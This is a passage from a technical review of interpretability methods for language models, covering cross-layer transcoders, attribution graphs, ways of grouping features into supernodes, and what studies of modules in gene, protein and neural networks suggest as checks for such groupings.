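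The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, of which an average of 88 were active per token. When Ameisen and colleagues used it to replace all the MLPs at once, the model's top choice for the next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of test prompts, a better result than with per-layer transcoders. They tested only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions.

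The advantage may depend on the model. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two kinds of transcoder behaved very similarly in an image model. Both stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers and got worse when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

### Building an attribution graph

A replacement model that changes half of the answers can't reliably explain any particular one, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They run the original model, save its attention patterns and the scaling factors in its normalisation layers, and hold both fixed in the corrected version. They then add back the CLT's reconstruction error at each layer and token position. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it may respond differently from the original model if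 someone changes an activation.

An attribution graph describes this corrected version. Its nodes are the active features at each position, the input tokens, the likely output tokens, and error nodes, which hold the parts the CLT failed to reconstruct. The edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of s, and wₛₜ adds up every direct route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder of t, including routes through attention. With attention fixed, these effects are linear, so the edges entering a feature sum exactly to its value before JumpReLU.

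Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the nodes that matter, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and rescale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1. If A now stands for the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose an output token gets 80 per cent of its input from feature F and 20 per cent directly from an input word, while F gets half of its input from that word and half from an error node. The word's total influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and the error node's is 0.4. The replacement score is the share that comes from input words, here 0.6. On one example prompt, the CLT graph had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer graph had 0.37. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of about 0.8 for its open CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B.

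Pruning then removes the nodes with little influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and lowers completeness by about 20 per cent. Completeness is a more lenient score that gives partial credit for each node whose inputs are mostly known. On an acronym prompt, the default pruning setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70, while a looser setting left 236 nodes and a completeness of 0.87.

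Unlike the clustering algorithm used with VPD, these graphs connect parts at different token positions. But because they hold attention fixed, they don't explain why the model attends to one token instead of another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the interesting step, which is how the model picked out the word that had followed "Aunt".

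### Why the nodes still need grouping

Ameisen and colleagues' model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features are active on the word "Digital", and they respond to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features influence the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues combine them into a supernode, a set of nodes treated as one because they appear to play the same role.

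Larger dictionaries make this problem worse by splitting general features into narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Each feature that promotes "during" covered only some of the prompts, and the features became less general as the CLT grew.

They tried to form supernodes automatically by clustering decoder vectors or the graph's adjacency matrix, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. This is probably because they sometimes group nodes that are active in similar contexts, sometimes nodes that promote similar outputs, and sometimes nodes with similar incoming and outgoing edges. The right grouping depends on the prompt. In a question about digital cameras, the meaning of the three "Digital" features would matter, and their shared first letter would be irrelevant.

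A supernode is also usually only one step of a mechanism, and the full mechanism is a chain of supernodes. In the invented bracket example, the parts that detect the opening bracket would form one supernode and the parts that predict the closing bracket would form another. An algorithm that looks for densely connected communities might merge these steps, which would group the whole mechanism together but hide how it works.

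Interventions suggest that the handmade groups of features, called supernodes, can capture real steps. For "36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku has one pathway that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, changing only the last digit, as expected from the graph. But they changed many features together, and in such tests they usually report the layer range that gives the largest effect. They didn't measure whether the supernodes were coherent and left readers to judge.

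Grouping by hand also takes a lot of work, since annotating a graph can take one or two hours and each graph covers a single prompt. Users of Draye and colleagues' software must still define the clusters themselves.

### Grouping features by their response to probes

*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) groups features by fixed rules instead of by hand. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a language model writes four or five related prompts, such as "A state in the United States is Texas". The method records where each CLT feature is most active on each prompt and summarises the results in seven numbers. Threshold rules then assign the feature one of four roles: detecting one word, detecting a family of related words, tracking a relationship, or promoting an upcoming word. Features with the same role and name form a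 supernode.

The extra prompts resolve ambiguities that a single prompt can't. For example, one feature is active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, so it might just detect that word. On the extra prompts it is also active on "the" and "as", always just before "capital", so the method names it "Say (capital)".

On the Dallas prompt, the rules placed 458 of 1,182 features in eight supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.83 and a replacement score of 0.53. A human-annotated graph for the same prompt had 21 features in five supernodes, with a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30. The automatic groups account for more of the graph, but they also contain more than 20 times as many features, so their higher scores don't show that the features are better grouped.

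In their causal test, Birardi and Paulo tried to swap one answer for another. For example, to turn a question about Indiana into one about Minnesota, they suppressed the features named after Indiana, its city and its capital, and amplified the corresponding Minnesota features. They ran 44,596 interventions across four domains. For each pair, they tried different combinations of groups and different strengths, and counted the pair as a success if any version worked. One control used the same number of random features in each layer, and another used the features with the most influence in the graph. They also searched over strengths for both controls.

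| Question | Pairs | Named groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the automatic methods, because the second control rules out the possibility that any set of influential features would work. In three of the four domains, the random control features suppressed the original answer more than the named groups did, but they rarely produced the intended new answer. A test that only checks whether removing a group lowers the right answer's probability can therefore make a poor group look good.

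The swaps reveal less about intermediate steps. Amplifying a group called "Say (Austin)" may make the model produce "Austin" without involving any of its information about Texas. Birardi and Paulo found that changing only the intermediate and answer groups worked better than changing all three, so features close to the output may account for much of the success.

They could compare their groups with human ones only for Dallas. With Dallas as the target and each of the other 49 states as the source, the automatic groups succeeded for 40 states and the human ones for 38. The features to suppress came from the automatic method in both cases, so only the amplified groups differed. The 21 hand-picked features did about as well, which suggests that a group can be causally effective without covering much of the graph.

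Birardi and Paulo did not compare their rules with geometric clustering, because they knew of no standard baseline, so we don't know whether spectral clustering of the same seven numbers would have worked as well. They later clustered the numbers and found a finer structure than their four roles. They adjusted the rules' thresholds on pilot examples but didn't test how sensitive the groups are to those thresholds.

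### Grouping features by their descriptions

A simpler option is to have a language model do the human annotator's work. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used per-layer transcoders on Gemma 2 2B, but their method works with any kind of part. GPT-5 mini first describes each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the remaining features in batches, and merges or removes groups. Annotating a graph of 40 to 80 features costs about five cents, and annotating one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents.

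To check the groups, Patel and colleagues gave a language model a group's description and asked it which one of ten features belonged to the group. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, it chose correctly 81 per cent of the time for automatic groups made from the top 50 features, 67 per cent for human groups, and 22 per cent for random groups. When asked to pick out texts that activate the group, it was right about 82 per cent of the time for both automatic and human groups, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

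These scores measure whether a label fits the members of its group. Groups made by sorting descriptions will score well easily, because features with similar descriptions are easy to describe together. The score for picking features rose to 93 per cent when the method grouped the whole graph, but the test may also have become easier. The nine wrong options come from ungrouped features, which are easier to reject when the method has already grouped nearly everything relevant.

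Patel and colleagues also wrote 100 questions like the Dallas one, half with a US state as the unstated intermediate step and half with a country. The method produced a group for that step in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the features were present but the method missed them, and in the third, the pruned graph contained no such features. GPT-5 mini is given the question and could surely link Dallas to Texas without the features, so the question may have biased it toward forming a Texas group. Its instructions require group names to come from the feature descriptions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

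Suppressing the intermediate group lowered the probability of the correct capital, and doubling the group's activation raised that probability, including on questions the model had originally got wrong. The published comparison doesn't include random groups of the same size as a control. The amplification result is still more convincing than the suppression result, because amplifying random features would be unlikely to reliably raise the probability of the correct answer.

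The method ignores each feature's layer, its token position and all the edges in the graph, so it groups features by meaning alone and can't distinguish features that share a description but act at different steps. On arithmetic, its labels were too coarse to capture the known structure. Patel and colleagues treat it as a way to generate hypotheses. They used it to annotate graphs for 1,000 prompts from Wikipedia, had a language model shortlist ten, and found two worth describing. In one, river features were active before the model continued "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", although the prompt doesn't mention water.

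### Groups that recur across prompts

*Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (Cao, Do and Thai, 2026) clusters sparse autoencoder features by comparing the texts that activate each feature most strongly, without using descriptions. Each feature's texts have weights that add up to 1. The method compares texts rather than the features' direction vectors because each layer represents things differently, which makes the vectors hard to compare across layers.

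The distance between two features is the least work needed to turn one feature's weights on texts into the other's. Suppose feature F has a weight of 0.6 on text 1 and 0.4 on text 2, while feature G has 0.5 on text 1 and 0.5 on text 3. If texts 2 and 3 are 0.1 apart and text 1 is 1 away from both, the least work comes from moving 0.4 from text 2 to text 3 and 0.1 from text 1 to text 3. The total is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.14. The features are close even though text 2 activates only F and text 3 activates only G. Ordinary coactivation counts would not capture this similarity. For circuits, Cao and colleagues measure the distance between texts using the model's activations at all layers.

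They tested the method on 200 circuits by asking a language model to describe half of a supernode's features and then recognise a feature from the other half. For circuits of 50 nodes in Gemma 2 2B, the language model succeeded 60 per cent of the time with the method's groups, 58 per cent with groups chosen by a language model, and 50 to 55 per cent with groups from three other methods. On GPT-2, comparing decoder vectors by angle did just as well as the method (69 per cent for both). The gains are modest, and the test measures only how recognisable the groups are.

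Cao and colleagues also look for groups that persist across prompts, which matters more for finding mechanisms. They take many circuits for similar behaviour, divide each into supernodes, and cluster the features by how often they land in the same supernode. They applied this to the numbered-list behaviour, which Marks and colleagues found to mix several routes. The clustering separated features that detect an opening bracket from features that continue a repeated pattern, including one that activates where "03" should follow an earlier "02". However, Cao and colleagues present these groups as case studies and don't test whether removing each group disables only its own route.

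Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, used a biology textbook instead of a set of related prompts. They connected features that were active in the same sentences and found that features from the same chapter lay close together. They had already used chapter information to help choose the features, so the match isn't fully independent. It also confirms only that the groups follow topics, as expected from coactivation over a textbook.

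### Connections that hold for every prompt

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) offers another way to avoid relying on a single prompt, because part of the connection between two features is the same on every input. Ameisen and colleagues compute this *virtual weight* by adding up the earlier feature's outputs to the layers before the later feature, then measuring how strongly the later feature responds to the sum. In principle, researchers could apply community detection to these weights without choosing any prompts.

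Millions of features share one residual stream, so almost all of them have some connection. Two features can have a large virtual weight between them that has no effect because they are never active together. For a feature that promotes names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

Ameisen and colleagues reduce this interference by multiplying the virtual weight Vᵢⱼ by a measure of coactivation:

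TWERA = Vᵢⱼ × E[aᵢaⱼ] / E[aⱼ]

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution, aᵢ and aⱼ are the activations of the earlier and later features, and E is an average over text. If activations are always 0 or 1, the fraction is the proportion of the later feature's activations in which the earlier feature is also active. A virtual weight of 5 gives a TWERA of 0.05 if that proportion is 1 per cent, while a virtual weight of 0.2 gives 0.2 if it is 100 per cent. The connection with the smaller weight therefore ranks higher because it is used more regularly.

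A graph weighted by TWERA is close to the combined graph that the VPD work seemed to need, because an edge requires both a direct connection and regular joint use. Sorting by TWERA made many more of the game feature's connections interpretable. But some of the strongest TWERA values came from tiny virtual weights, so coactivation can dominate the measure. TWERA also misses inhibition, since a feature that reliably switches another off is never active with it. It leaves out connections through attention as well.

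Restricting the features to one task works better. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition problems, and found that most of the remaining connections made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both fed features that promote numbers ending in 5. They found global connections hard to understand in most other cases, and this approach still requires someone to choose the task.

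### Steps that a CLT can skip

Because its features can write to several layers, a CLT can merge near-copies, but it can also merge distinct steps. Suppose the MLP in layer 1 reads "Dallas" and writes "Texas", and the MLP in layer 2 reads "Texas" and writes "Austin". A faithful CLT would have a Dallas feature followed by a Texas feature. But a single Dallas feature could write "Texas" to layer 1's output and "Austin" to layer 2's. Both versions reproduce every MLP output perfectly. But if you changed "Texas" to "California" between the layers, the model would write "Sacramento", while the second CLT would still write "Austin".

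The sparsity penalty is lower for the unfaithful version. If each output is a vector of length 1, and c and the activations are also 1, two separate features have a total penalty of 2 × tanh(1), or about 1.52. The single feature's decoder vectors have a combined length of √2, so its penalty is tanh(√2), or about 0.89, which is roughly 40 per cent less for the same reconstruction.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 conference paper, demonstrates the problem in a toy network that computes a logical function in several known steps. The CLT replaced the deep circuit with a sum of shallow, single-step circuits. Its behaviour matched the network's, but the graph didn't show the steps the network actually took.

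Ameisen and colleagues had acknowledged a version of this in the Copenhagen example. The per-layer graph shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, and the two then reinforcing each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph doesn't show this exchange. If the exchange happens in the model, merging the Copenhagen features simplified the graph by removing part of the mechanism.

One reply is that a transcoder has to match the model after every layer, not only at the end. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, published in the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2025, compares this to sorting algorithms, where two that have the same memory contents after every step are probably the same algorithm. The argument fits per-layer transcoders better than CLTs, since a CLT can predict layer 10's output directly from features in layer 1. But even a per-layer transcoder can depart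 from the network's own method. In the article's example, the network computes absolute values, and an input repeated often in the training data can lead the transcoder to memorise it, because a single feature for that input incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than several features that calculate the answer.

A CLT also can't have a single feature for "the sum is 5" directly after the input, because the contributions of the two numbers add up before JumpReLU. A feature that responds to both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The CLT can instead have a separate feature for each pair of digits that sums to 5, with only one active at a time. A larger dictionary has more room for such lookup tables, so increasing its size alone probably won't solve the problem.

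Direct tests of attribution graphs give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model and found that the graph's influence scores predicted the effects on other features fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the original model and the corrected replacement model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew substantially over further layers. The results didn't improve with larger CLTs and in some respects got worse. Short connections in these graphs are therefore more trustworthy than long ones, which is a limitation for a method meant to reveal mechanisms that span many layers.

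Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests a CLT on a behaviour already traced in GPT-2. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", certain MLP neurons promote years later than the starting year and suppress earlier ones. The CLT found relevant features, but they were less tidy than the neurons. One of the most influential features mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year, and another had an effect only when the starting year was 11. These look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison. However, Goodfire selected the features using only the 1711 prompt, which favours features specific to 11, and measured each feature's effect in isolation.

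### CLTs compared with VPD

VPD trains with ablation masks that penalise lookup tables. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs on their 67-million-parameter model. They replaced all four MLPs at once and measured how much worse the model predicted text.

Counting active parts fairly is difficult because a CLT feature writes to several layers, while VPD splits each MLP into two matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore counted in three ways: active parts per module, active parts used to reconstruct each MLP's output, and total active parameters. On all three, VPD lost less accuracy than the transcoders at the same level of sparsity. But they had trained VPD to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations. When they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a clear overall lead.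 It still did reasonably well on objectives it hadn't been trained for, while the transcoders tended to overfit to their own.

In another test, which measured how interpretable the parts were, a language model had to find the one text in a set that didn't activate a given part. VPD scored about as well as transcoders trained layer by layer, if a subcomponent counted as active only when its causal importance was above 0.1. It scored better than transcoders trained on the final output.

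Transcoders and VPD differed most clearly in feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the dictionaries from about 4,000 to 32,000 features, the transcoders used more features, and a further check confirmed that many were narrower versions of existing ones. The number of live subcomponents in VPD hardly depended on how many it started with, because the masks that penalise lookup tables also penalise narrow copies.

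Some of the grouping that CLTs need rejoins features that were split, such as the many features that promote "during", so VPD should need less of it. But each VPD subcomponent is confined to one matrix, so VPD can't merge a chain of near-copies across layers as a CLT does. VPD also covers the attention matrices, which CLTs leave out. Ameisen and colleagues trained a CLT with 30 million features on Claude 3.5 Haiku, while the VPD results come from a far smaller model. Bushnaq and colleagues compared individual parts, so their results don't show which method gives better groups.

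## What research on biological networks found about modules

Biologists have been clustering networks of genes, proteins and neurons for about two decades, often with the algorithms that interpretability researchers now use. *Functional cartography of complex metabolic networks* (2005) describes a search for the partition with the highest modularity score (Q) in networks of the chemical reactions inside cells. Biologists hoped that densely connected groups would be functional units. Some were, and a few pointed to disease genes or drug targets. But biologists also met several problems that have close counterparts in neural networks, and each suggests a check.

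### Many groupings with almost the same score

Researchers who maximise Q usually report a single partition, but *The performance of modularity maximization in practical contexts* (Good, de Montjoye and Clauset, 2009) showed that many others can score nearly as well. Suppose a network consists of k equally large groups with few links between them. Merging two of the groups lowers Q by at most 2/k², which is 0.005 for 20 groups. If the 20 groups form a chain, there are 969 ways to choose three of the 19 neighbouring pairs and merge each pair, and none of them lowers Q by more than 0.03. The number of such alternatives grows at least exponentially with k, so the best partition becomes harder to pick out as a network becomes more modular.

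Good and colleagues then looked at real metabolic networks, including the network of the bacterium *Treponema pallidum*, with 482 nodes and 1,223 edges. They sampled about 1,200 partitions with simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse partition to avoid getting stuck. The high-scoring partitions would still be useful if they disagreed only about small groups. To check, they kept the nine largest groups in each partition, merged the rest into one, and measured the distance between the resulting partitions. The average distance fell by only 0.05 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in a random graph with the same degrees. Differences in the two largest groups explained almost half of the disagreement.

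Repeating one algorithm can hide this problem. The average density of the groups varied less than half as much across Louvain partitions as across the annealed ones, because Louvain tends to find similar partitions each time. The corresponding check in a neural network is to repeat the clustering with different random seeds and with at least one algorithm that searches differently, then record how often each pair of parts is in the same group. This check is probably more important for coactivation graphs than for most others, since Good and colleagues expect more rival partitions in dense and weighted networks. They expect other scoring functions to have the same problem, though they analysed only modularity in detail.

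They also show that the maximum Q tends to rise towards 1 as a network gains modules. A higher Q in a larger language model therefore wouldn't show that the larger model is more modular.

### Scoring 75 methods against genetic data

Biologists don't know the correct partition of a gene network either, so Choobdar, Ahsen and colleagues scored modules against outside evidence in *Assessment of network module identification across complex diseases* (2019). They ran an open contest in the DREAM series, with more than 400 participants and six human networks. The networks included two of protein interactions, one of signalling pathways, and one that linked genes with correlated activity. The organisers replaced gene names with random numbers, so participants could use only the structure of the networks. Each team had to return non-overlapping modules of 3 to 100 genes.

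The scores came from genome-wide association studies, which look for DNA variants that are more common in people with a particular disease or trait. A module got a point if its genes had unusually strong links to at least one trait, with a threshold that allowed about 5 per cent of the points to be false. None of the six networks came from this kind of data, so the test was independent of the clustering. The organisers used 76 studies for feedback during the contest and kept another 104 for the final scores, which limited how much a team could gain by tuning its method to the feedback.

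Of the 75 final methods, 42 clustered each network separately. The best five of these found between 55 and 60 trait-linked modules across all six networks, and none of the others found more than 50. Those totals are small, given that submissions contained up to 1,552 modules for a single network. No single type of method did best, as the top five included spectral clustering with a new distance measure, modularity maximisation and a method based on random walks.

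Modularity was a weak predictor of a method's final score. The correlation was 0.45, so modularity accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in scores between methods. Neither the number of modules nor their average size predicted the score. A later study using the same data, *Adapting Community Detection Algorithms for Disease Module Identification in Heterogeneous Biological Networks*, nevertheless reports that looking for small, compact modules produced 50 per cent more disease-relevant modules than traditional approaches did.

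Only 46 per cent of the trait-linked modules were found by several methods applied to the same network. Keeping only recurring modules would therefore have discarded more than half of those with genetic support. Recurrence is still a reason to trust a group, but a group shouldn't be dropped just because it doesn't recur. Choobdar and colleagues recommend using several types of method and keeping their results separate. A consensus was competitive only when it combined the results of more than 20 methods.

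Researchers could run a similar contest for grouping the parts of a language model. They would give each algorithm the same graph and score its groups on ablations that none of the algorithms had used. The final test should include both texts and behaviours that nobody saw while tuning the algorithms.

The other 33 methods in the contest tried to combine information from several networks. Three scored slightly higher than the best single-network method, but the difference wasn't significant. The highest-scoring team had merged the two protein networks and ignored the rest. Choobdar and colleagues suspect that the six networks weren't related closely enough for combining them to help. Combining coactivation, attribution and weights in one graph could run into the same problem, so it would be worth checking whether the combined graph gives better groups than each kind of edge does alone.

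Some modules were clear successes. One module of 25 genes was linked to height. Ten of those genes had independent support, because they either cause inherited disorders of skeletal growth or had variants linked to height in a separate study published after the contest. The module also included *BMP1*, which can cause a brittle-bone disease associated with short stature, although the height studies had found no link to it. Another module, for rheumatoid arthritis, contained an immune pathway that an approved drug already blocks. These results show that a partition based on structure alone can group genes in biologically meaningful ways, at least for the minority of modules that pass an outside test.

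### Genes that correlate because of a common cause

A co-expression network links genes whose activity rises and falls together across samples. Biologists often treat a cluster of these genes as a set that works together. But Pavlidis (2020) points out in *Untangling the effects of cellular composition on coexpression analysis* that most co-expression studies use bulk tissue, which mixes many types of cell. If one sample contains more immune cells than another, every gene active mainly in immune cells will appear more active in that sample, whether or not those genes work together.

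*RNA Network Interactions During Differentiation of Human Trophoblasts* gives a simple numerical example. Let Z be the common cause, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Genes X and Y each equal Z plus their own independent noise, also with a variance of 1. X and Y then have a variance of 2 and a covariance of 1, so their correlation is 1/2, even though neither affects the other. The partial correlation, which measures what remains after accounting for Z, has the numerator

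r(X,Y) − r(X,Z) × r(Y,Z) = 0.5 − 0.707 × 0.707 = 0

and correctly shows no direct link.

Such effects are common in real tissue. *Cell-Type Heterogeneity in Adipose Tissue Is Associated with Complex Traits* reports that 11 of the 13 co-expression modules in human fat correlated with the proportion of some cell type. *Human Subcutaneous Adipose Transcriptomes Link Mitochondrial Transcription to Metabolic Heterogeneity in Obesity* (2026) reports that, in one dataset, adjusting for cell composition cut the strength of a module's link to metabolic health from 1.104 to 0.575. About half of the link remained, so the confounding was large but may not explain all of it.

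Biologists disagree about how much this matters in general. *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression networks* (2025) describes work that found similar main co-expression patterns across cell types, but criticizes some of that work for using only genes that are highly active in every type. Some modules clearly reflect more than cell composition. *Transcriptome organization of white blood cells through gene co-expression network analysis* (2024) found modules for systems that operate in several cell types.

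One remedy is to estimate the hidden causes from the data and remove their effects before building the network. Parsana, Ruberman and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing confounding artifacts in reconstruction of gene co-expression networks*, tried this on eight human tissues, with 304 to 430 samples each. They removed the largest principal components, the patterns of variation that affect many genes at once. They counted a link as correct if its two genes shared a known pathway. In most tissues, the corrected networks had fewer false links and smaller modules. Correcting only for one known technical factor, such as RNA quality, made little difference. Removing components didn't help recover links the original network had missed, and Parsana and colleagues warn that it can delete real biological signals.

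In a language model, the topic of a text can act like a type of cell. Suppose a tenth of all passages are mathematical, and a bracket-closing part and a Greek-letter part are active only in those passages, each on a random half of them. The correlation between the two parts is 0 within the mathematical passages but 0.47 over all passages. The z-scores that Shilov and colleagues use would not remove this link, because they correct only for how often each part matters, not for what else the passages have in common. Counting coactivation over whole prompts also resembles measuring bulk tissue, since it combines activity from many token positions.

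The corresponding check is to recalculate coactivation within one topic, or after accounting for the tokens that trigger both parts. But a mechanism's own trigger is also a common cause, so this check can remove real correlations as well as false ones. For example, if every passage in a sample contains an opening bracket, parts that always respond to brackets will be active in all of them, and their correlation will disappear. A researcher therefore has to decide which causes lie outside the proposed mechanism.

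A related problem in comparing datasets is that changes in average activity can look like changes in links. Farahbod and Pavlidis (2018), in *Differential coexpression in human tissues*, compared co-expression networks for five tissues and found that between 3 and 32 per cent of links were specific to one tissue. Changes in the genes' average activity explained up to 75 per cent of these apparent differences. If two parts of a language model coactivate in code but not in prose, researchers should first check whether both parts are just active more often in code.

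### Several functions from the same genes

Even a graph of true causal connections may not divide into functional groups. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, studied the gap genes, which help lay out the body segments of a fly embryo. Four of these genes, *hb*, *Kr*, *kni* and *gt*, regulate one another so densely that a partitioning algorithm cannot divide them sensibly. Yet the system behaves differently in different parts of the embryo, with the boundaries between regions of gene activity staying still towards the front and moving forward over time further back.

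Verd and colleagues used a mathematical model that earlier work had fitted to measurements of real embryos. For each position along the embryo, they removed one gene at a time from the model and checked whether the remaining genes still behaved correctly. In three regions, the model could do without one of the four:

| Distance from the front end | Gene not needed | Genes in the module | Boundaries |
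|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *kni* | *hb*, *Kr*, *gt* | Still |
| 49–59% | *gt* | *hb*, *Kr*, *kni* | Still up to 52%, then moving |
| 61–75% | *hb* | *Kr*, *kni*, *gt* | Moving |

Any two of these modules share two of their three genes, and *Kr* belongs to all three. The modules have the same wiring and differ only in the strength of their connections and in the signals they receive from outside. Verd and colleagues call them dynamical modules because the paper defines them by their behaviour rather than by their position in the graph.

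The modules helped explain a difference between species. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the moving boundaries start at about 40 per cent instead of 52. In the model, strengthening the repression of *hb* by *Kr* shifted the starting point forward within the middle module, as the species difference requires. The front module needed further changes before its boundaries would move too.

The modules didn't match the full model perfectly. The rear module reproduced the full model only as far as 63 per cent, possibly because a fourth module takes part further back. The middle module produced nearly the same changes in gene activity as the full model, but partly through different dynamics. A group of neural network parts could likewise pass a sufficiency test without computing the answer the way the full network does.

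In an average over the whole embryo, all four genes matter and the modules can't be told apart. The way to check for shared parts in a neural network is to find which parts are needed on each kind of input before grouping them, and to let groups overlap. Marks and colleagues' method of clustering positions in text comes closest to this.

Structural modules do work in other systems, and Verd and colleagues cite their success in explaining butterfly wing spots, beetle horns and the larval skeletons of sea urchins. *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* (2017) examines how far modules can overlap in principle. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues searched all 1,200 ways of wiring two genes in their model of a row of 33 cells, looking for two functions. In lateral induction, each cell switches on its neighbours, so a single state spreads along the row. In lateral inhibition,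 each cell switches its neighbours off, which produces an alternating pattern.

They found 258 wirings that could perform either function if the connection strengths were allowed to change. In 72 of them, changing the background activity of one gene was enough to switch between the functions, while every connection stayed the same. This resembles a trained neural network, whose weights are fixed while its inputs vary.

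These 72 wirings include 13 minimal designs, which fall into two classes. A hybrid circuit contains a smaller circuit for each function, even though both use the same two genes. An emergent circuit contains a smaller circuit for at most one of them. In the example that Jiménez and colleagues analyse most closely, a small sub-circuit produces the alternating pattern, but spreading requires every connection in the full circuit. The emergent circuits were as robust as the hybrids in simulation, so there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't evolve. The survey can't show how common emergent circuits are in nature.

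This suggests testing smaller subsets of a proposed group separately for each behaviour it supports. If no smaller subset is sufficient for one of the behaviours, dividing the group will produce pieces that can't explain that behaviour by themselves. The shape of the graph won't show whether a smaller subset is sufficient. According to *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits* (2015), each of 64 simple functions could be performed by at least 60 per cent of 104 possible three-gene wirings, and eight of the functions could be performed by all 104.

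### Lesions in a microprocessor

Complete access to a network might make these problems manageable for interpretability researchers. Jonas and Kording (2017) tested a similar idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* by applying standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They had a simulation of all 3,510 transistors and every connection between them, and they could disable any transistor. They could also judge the results, because engineers understand the chip completely.

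In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time in a simulated chip and checked whether it could still start three games: *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. In 1,565 cases nothing changed, and in 1,560 all three games failed. The other 385 transistors mattered for only one or two of the games. The ones that mattered only for *Donkey Kong* perform basic operations, such as addition, that the game needs when it starts, so they are not specific to *Donkey Kong*.

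Clustering didn't explain the chip either. An earlier analysis of part of the wiring had grouped transistors into several types, some of which matched real roles, such as storing a state or controlling a register. But the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the clusters didn't show how it carries out a program. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The patterns were real, but they explained little about how the chip processes information.

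The experiment has limits as a guide to neural networks. Jonas and Kording recorded only the start of each game. They also removed transistors one at a time, so they couldn't detect the kind of redundancy that Shilov and colleagues found in the "an" neurons. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would be more informative if the chip could repeat a single operation, such as one kind of sum. This is easier to do with a language model, because researchers can write prompts that differ in only one respect.

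Jonas and Kording also discuss a demanding standard, under which a person understands part of a system only if they can describe its inputs, outputs and internal steps well enough to build a replacement. For a group of neural network parts, this would mean replacing the group with a short hand-written program and checking that the model behaves as before, including on inputs not used to find the group. Necessity and sufficiency tests are easier to pass, because they don't require anyone to know what the group computes.

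### Modules as hypotheses about brains

Neuroscientists have had more success when they treat communities as suggestions for experiments. *Rethinking scale in network neuroscience* (Betzel, Seguin and Puxeddu, 2025) reviews work on connectomes, which are maps of the connections in a nervous system. At the coarsest scale, brain scans give a network of regions, and its communities often match systems already known from other evidence, such as those for vision and movement. But a region contains a huge number of neurons, so a community of regions doesn't show how any particular computation works. Communities of whole weight matrices in a language model have much the same limitation.

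Betzel and colleagues argue that community detection is more useful on complete maps of individual neurons, which exist for the fruit fly and the worm *C. elegans*. They illustrate this with two communities from the fly's brain. In one, all the neurons have the same expert label, "tangential cell". The other contains several types of neuron, all broadly related to taste. The second community might be a mistake or a circuit that combines different types of cell, and researchers can't tell which from the wiring alone. But they can switch individual neurons on or off in these animals and observe the effects, so if a community suggests a circuit for a behaviour, they can test it experimentally.

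The same approach applies when a group of features in a language model doesn't match existing labels. If the features have unrelated descriptions, researchers can learn more by ablating the group and measuring the effect on the behaviours it seems to support than by discarding it.

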